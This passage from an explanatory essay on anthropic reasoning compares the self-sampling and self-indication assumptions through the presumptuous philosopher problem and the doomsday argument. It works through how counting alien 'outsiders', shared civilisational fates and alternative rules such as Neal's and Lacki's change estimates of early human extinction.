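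Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories had equal priors, but suggests that a larger universe may deserve a lower prior. Suppose a stranger asks you for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. You would refuse, and Olum thinks you would still refuse if the promise rose to ten million dollars, so your trust must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. In the same way, perhaps the prior of a cosmological theory should fall as the size of its universe grows.

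Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. They also give a second version of the story, in which both theories predict a universe of the same size but one predicts a trillion times as many observers in it, so a prior based on size can't favor either theory. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the theory with more observers, and loses when an experiment supports the other. Because the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, the philosopher still gives the other theory a probability of only about one in a million, and agrees to bet again.

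Carlsmith agrees that this is a very bad result for SIA, but points out that SSA gives the same result if there are enough outsiders. With K background outsiders, the Bayes factor that SSA gives in favour of the more populous theory is

10¹² × (10²⁴ + K)/(10³⁶ + K).

With no outsiders, the factor is 1, so SSA favours neither theory. It rises to about 2 if K is 10²⁴, about a million if K is 10³⁰, and about half a trillion if K is 10³⁶. SSA therefore avoids the philosopher's conclusion only if there are few enough outsiders.

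SSA can also be presumptuous in the other direction. In another of Carlsmith's cases, Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and the more populous theory adds only observers who can tell that they are not at the centre. SIA favours neither theory, because the number of people you could be is the same on both. With the same populations as before and everyone in the reference class, SSA favours the less populous theory by a trillion to one. So this reply gives SSA no clear advantage, because in a populous universe its dependence on outsiders leads to the presumptuousness that its defenders hoped to avoid.

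Accepting the dependence also means counting observers whom no signal from us can ever reach. Even Ćirković, who opposes SIA, has doubts about this. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001), he sees no particular difficulty in counting observers in regions that are not yet in causal contact with us, but says it is unclear whether to count those in regions that never will be. He also questions whether observers in other universes belong in our reference class at all.

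### Counting only observers in your own state

Two other rules exclude outsiders from the calculation without adopting SIA as a principle. The first is Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, which needs no reference class. You ask how probable it is under each theory that someone exists with exactly your memories, and you ignore the further fact that this person is you. If a theory predicts n people who might have had your memories, each with the same tiny probability ε, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When nε is small, this is very close to nε, so you compare theories by n, as under SIA. Strangers whose lives are plainly unlike yours couldn't have had your memories, so K doesn't affect the comparison.

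The rule works only if you include all your memories. In Neal's example, researchers recruit you for an experiment with anywhere from one to twenty subjects, and each number is equally likely. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you use only the fact that some subject got that sequence, twenty subjects are about seven times as likely as one. If you also use everything else you remember, they are twenty times as likely, which is SIA's answer.

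This is the same calculation as Hartle and Srednicki's, but with far more detailed evidence. It also fails in the same case, when the universe is so large that someone almost certainly has your memories, so Neal sets such universes aside. Neal also accepts the philosopher's reasoning when two theories differ in the density of observers, which is the case Bostrom and Ćirković devised as an objection to SIA. Neal thinks the story supports no clear conclusion when the theories differ in the size of the universe.

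In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) keep the idea of a random draw but limit it to observers in the same "subjective state", meaning observers with exactly the same beliefs about themselves and their surroundings. Under their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference, you calculate a theory's predictions as if your present instant were drawn at random from all the instants in that state, across all the universes the theory allows.

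Suppose a theory gives a probability of 1/3 to a universe with one person in your state and 2/3 to a universe with two. In each universe, exactly one person in your state is about to have a heart attack. You should weight each universe by its probability and its number of people in your state, which gives you a 60 per cent chance of a heart attack.

Hartle and Srednicki would call this the selection fallacy, since nobody drew you at random. Azhar and colleagues answer with a thought experiment in which five clones replace one person. Each clone wakes in a room numbered by the order in which the clones were made, and also has a second number from 1 to 5, assigned at random. The clones see neither number but can bet on both, losing a dollar if wrong and winning ten if right. After a hundred rounds of cloning and betting, 99.77 per cent of the clones are ahead, whether they bet on the room number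 or the random one. Azhar and colleagues conclude that the lack of a random process makes no relevant difference.

This reply defends the random draw but not the counting of outsiders. Azhar and colleagues agree that it would be absurd to reject life on Jupiter because it would make humans untypical, but reply that their principle doesn't require this, because humans and Jovians are not in the same subjective state. They replace the Jovians with people who carry an undetectable gene. Theory A predicts 100 billion carriers and 100 million non-carriers, while theory B predicts only the 100 million non-carriers. You might be a carrier when you take a drug that cures carriers of an illness but makes it worse in everyone else. You then get worse, which had a probability of 1/1,001 on theory A and 1 on theory B, so the result strongly favours B.

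Under this principle, K doesn't affect the result if the strangers were never in your subjective state. If a fair coin puts one person in a white room on heads and two on tails, the principle gives heads a probability of 1/3 however many people live elsewhere. But Azhar and colleagues use the number of observers only to work out what a given theory predicts. They don't let it raise the theory's prior, which they think would lead to the presumptuous philosopher problem. So if the one-person and two-person worlds came from rival theories with equal priors instead of a coin toss, each theory would stay at 1/2.

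The same restriction separates the principle from SIA in the case of the gene. SIA would favour theory A by 1,001 to one before you took the drug, because theory A has 1,001 times as many people you could be. The drug's effect would then cancel this advantage exactly, returning the theories to the doctor's priors. Azhar and colleagues start from those priors without SIA's adjustment, so the carriers still count against theory A after you have learned that you aren't one.

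## What does the dependence do to the doomsday argument?

The doomsday argument applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to our place in human history. Its conclusion is that humanity is more likely to die out early than the ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and diseases suggests. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989.

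The usual illustration uses two urns. One holds ten balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You pick an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random and get number 7. You should now be 99.999 per cent sure that you picked the small urn. Carter and Leslie treat your birth rank (your position in the order of all human births) like the number on the ball.

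*The Doomsday Argument*, the sixth chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, gives an example in which either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever have lived. The ordinary evidence leads you to give the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent and the larger 95 per cent, and your birth rank is about 60 billion. If all humans make up your reference class, SSA gives you a one in 200 billion chance of having that exact rank on the smaller total, and one in 200 trillion on the larger. The resulting Bayes factor of 1,000 raises the probability of the smaller total from 5 to about 98 per cent.

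"Early extinction" here means the smaller total, which still allows another 140 billion births. With a steady population of twelve billion and lifespans of eighty years, these would take more than nine hundred years. The argument also only shifts the probability you started with, so someone who began by giving early extinction one chance in a million would end at about one in a thousand.

### Counting the aliens

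This calculation assumes that humans are the only observers in the reference class. Bostrom's no-outsider requirement, from the 1996 paper, makes that assumption explicit. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the seventh chapter of the same book, says that you must not apply SSA while ignoring beings who belong in your reference class. This is why the thousand people already alive mattered in the 1996 paper's coin toss.

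The same paper describes a case closer to the doomsday argument. Experimenters put 303 sleeping people into four buildings, each with a hundred floors. Three buildings have one sleeper on every floor, and the fourth has sleepers only on its lowest three. The experimenters choose a building at random and wake everyone in it. You wake up and then learn that you are on the second floor. If you reason only about the people in the chosen building, as the doomsday argument does, learning your floor lowers the probability that the building is full from 75 to 8 per cent. But 300 of the 303 sleepers were in full buildings, so on waking you should already have been 99 per cent sure that you were in one. Learning your floor then lowers that to 75 per cent. Bostrom holds that 75 per cent is right even if the experiment is run only once, because of the billions of people outside it.

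The seventh chapter applies this reasoning to aliens. Suppose you know that the universe contains a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each, but you don't know which kind humanity is. A large civilisation has a thousand times as many people as a small one, so before you consider your birth rank, the fact that you are human multiplies your prior odds that humanity is large by a thousand. Learning that you are among the first 200 billion humans divides those odds by a thousand. The two effects cancel, and the probability of early extinction stays at 5 per cent.

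Bostrom uses the requirement to answer an objection by Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver. They argued that applying the doomsday argument to the minutes of your life since you first heard of it implies that you should expect to die before you finish reading their article. Bostrom replies that the minutes of other people's lives are outsiders here, and we know roughly how many of those people live long. It seems right to count outsiders when we have good statistics on them, as we do in this case.

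We have no such statistics on aliens, but we can calculate what difference they would make. Suppose that K aliens belong to the reference class and exist whatever happens to humanity. You know your birth rank, so there is one candidate on each hypothesis, and the general rule gives a Bayes factor in favour of early extinction of

(2 × 10¹⁴ + K)/(2 × 10¹¹ + K).

| Alien observers (K) | Bayes factor | P(early extinction) |
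|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 98.1% |
| 2 × 10¹² | 91.8 | 82.9% |
| 2 × 10¹³ | 10.9 | 36.4% |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 | 9.5% |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.01 | 5.05% |
| SIA, any K | 1 | 5% |

About 11 trillion aliens would lower the probability of early extinction to 50 per cent. That is the population of some 55 civilisations that each die out after 200 billion people. A single civilisation of 200 trillion would lower the probability to 9.5 per cent. The number of aliens needed to lower it this much depends on how large humanity might become. If the alternative to early extinction is a galactic future with 10²⁰ humans, 200 trillion aliens make almost no difference, and the probability of early extinction stays above 99.99 per cent.

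### How sure can you be of the aliens?

The table assumes the number of aliens is known. If you are unsure whether they exist, SSA also makes you doubt that they do, as it did with the Jovians.

Suppose you give equal prior probability to there being no aliens and to there being 2 × 10¹⁶, and you think their existence is independent of humanity's fate. After you account for your birth rank, the probability that the aliens exist falls to about 0.02 per cent. The probability of early extinction stays at about 98 per cent, nearly the same as if you had never considered aliens.

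Aliens can therefore weaken the doomsday argument only if there is strong independent evidence for them. In this example, the evidence would have to favour them by about 5,000 to one to restore even odds that they exist, and the probability of early extinction would still be about 52 per cent. To get that probability below 10 per cent, the evidence would have to favour them by about 90,000 to one.

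In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) reverses Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. In Gerig's version, scientists find traces of an extinct alien civilisation, and two equally plausible theories about its size differ by a factor of a trillion. SSA favours the theory with the smaller civilisation by about a trillion to one, because we are human.

In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) imagines that astronomers discover a society spread across a galaxy. SSA can count so heavily against such a population that a hoax or a mistake would be the better explanation, even if the chance of one were only one in a billion. Lacki objects that no realistic observation could then convince you that the society exists.

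Lacki also applies the reasoning to other people. Suppose you give one chance in a billion to solipsism, the idea that yours is the only mind and everyone else is an illusion. Under SSA, you are a hundred billion times less likely to be this particular person if about a hundred billion people have really lived than if you are the only one. Your credence in solipsism then rises to about 99 per cent. Applying SSA to observer-moments is worse, because it also counts against your having a past or a future.

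Lacki describes a way to avoid this result. Solipsism leaves open which person is real. If it could have been any of a hundred billion people, the hypothesis that it is you gets only a hundred-billionth of the original credence, and the effect disappears. A defender of SSA can use this reply against solipsism, but it doesn't help with Gerig's extinct civilisation, where the same humans exist under both theories.

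### When civilisations share a fate

The table is also based on the assumption that the number of aliens doesn't depend on what happens to us. Suppose instead that a million civilisations share one fate, so that either they all end at 200 billion people each or they all reach 200 trillion each. The total population is then a thousand times larger if they survive, as in the case where humans are alone. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,000 again, and the probability of early extinction returns to 98 per cent.

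Bostrom acknowledges this limit. In the example with two million civilisations, you knew that half of them were small. If you only suspect that aliens exist and have no idea how many of their civilisations die young, SSA tells you to raise your estimate of how many do, and therefore of the chance that humanity will too.

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, develop this into what they call the universal doomsday argument. They start from a theory on which the universe contains infinitely many civilisations. Some are bound to be long-lived, so our birth rank no longer gives us any special reason to expect humanity to die out. But if long-lived civilisations were common, nearly everyone would live in one, and late in its history. We live early, which is evidence that such civilisations are rare.

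Knobe and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike. The doomsday argument gives you no reason to think that a particular asteroid is heading for Earth, because that asteroid's orbit doesn't affect other civilisations. But the process that forms planetary systems might leave most of them with far more asteroids than we realise. That would shorten the lives of civilisations everywhere, so the argument gives you reason to think this possibility more likely than you did before. Knobe and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to prevent human extinction should worry more about dangers that threaten civilisations in general.

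Gerig agrees with Knobe and colleagues' conclusion but finds a mistake in their calculation. They start with the probability that a randomly chosen civilisation is short-lived, then update it with the probability of our birth rank if *our* civilisation is short-lived. Gerig argues that they should instead compare theories about how common short-lived civilisations are.

Gerig later did this with two of the original authors. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, let f be the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived, and R the number of times larger a long-lived civilisation is than a short-lived one. On SSA, the probability of living as early as we do is

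1/(1 + f(R − 1)).

This is 1 if no civilisation is long-lived and 1/R if they all are. If you begin by treating every value of f as equally likely, your prior probability that humanity will be long-lived is 1/2. After you take account of living early, it becomes

1/ln R − 1/(R − 1).

When R is a million, humanity's chance of survival is about 7 per cent, compared with about one in a million under the original doomsday argument. With Bostrom's populations, R is 1,000 and the chance is about 14 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent. The chances are much higher than in the original argument because the prior includes many intermediate possibilities, in which a fair share of civilisations survive.

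The result depends heavily on the prior, because SSA greatly magnifies a small initial credence that almost no civilisation survives. In another model by Gerig and colleagues, half of all civilisations survive each threat, but you don't know how many threats there are. They compare two priors for that number, both of which give humanity roughly a 40 per cent chance of long-term survival at the start. If your credence in large numbers of threats falls off very steeply, the chance drops to between 2 and 3 per cent. If it falls off more gradually, the chance drops to about four in a million when R is a billion.

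The same formula shows how sure you have to be that civilisations don't share a fate. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that they meet their fates independently, with 5 per cent of them dying out early. You give the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that they all share one fate, which has a 5 per cent chance of being early extinction. Your prior for early human extinction is then 5 per cent overall. With Bostrom's populations, accounting for your birth rank raises it to 36 per cent, however many civilisations there are. If you had given 10 per cent to a shared fate, the probability would rise to 84 per cent.

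### Is the escape worth having?

Opinions differ on whether a defender of SSA should welcome the effect of aliens on the doomsday argument. Leslie rejects the no-outsider requirement. Gerig and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that our prospects are better than the original argument implied, though they don't call those prospects good. Carlsmith calls rescues that rely on extra observers hacky.

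In reply to Olum's complaint about unreachable aliens, Bostrom argues that we could learn nothing about distant places by studying our surroundings if our beliefs about the two were never connected. That is true, but it doesn't explain why our estimated probability of extinction should fall from 98 per cent to less than 10 per cent when we learn of a distant civilisation that gives us no information about the dangers we face.

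The self-indication assumption (SIA) avoids the question, because the extra weight it gives to larger populations exactly cancels the shift caused by your birth rank. The probability of early extinction stays at 5 per cent for every value of K, and the universal doomsday argument fails in the same way. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to accept SIA, and the 2013 paper works out only what follows if you don't accept it.

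Lacki objects that nobody reasons as SIA requires. Before considering your birth rank, you would have to think a galactic future at least 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100, and then return to even odds when you learn that you live in the twenty-first century.

Gerig argues that the doomsday argument can still succeed even if larger populations make your existence more likely. Suppose each person who exists is picked at random from an enormous but finite number of possible people. In one small world, your chance of existing grows with the population. But if there are enough worlds, every possible person almost certainly exists in one of them, whether civilisations are short-lived or long-lived. Your existence then no longer supports the hypothesis that civilisations are long-lived, but your early birth rank is still evidence against it. SIA as defined here avoids this result because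 it counts all the people you could be and sets no upper limit on their number.

Lacki's own solution separates credence about what the world contains from credence about where you are in it. Learning where you are doesn't by itself change your credence about what the world contains. A person with your memories of the early twenty-first century could only have been born at about this point in history. That person exists whether humanity dies out soon or lasts for millions of years, so your birth rank isn't evidence for either outcome, and the number of aliens doesn't matter.

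To explain how we can learn from experiments in a universe so large that every result occurs somewhere, Lacki labels our planet Earth 1 and asks what each theory predicts for it, without giving the label any deeper meaning. If we could use labels in the same way for birth ranks, the doomsday argument would return. Lacki rules this out because a theory of human history already determines which people have which ranks, whereas in an ordinary experiment any observer might get any of the results.
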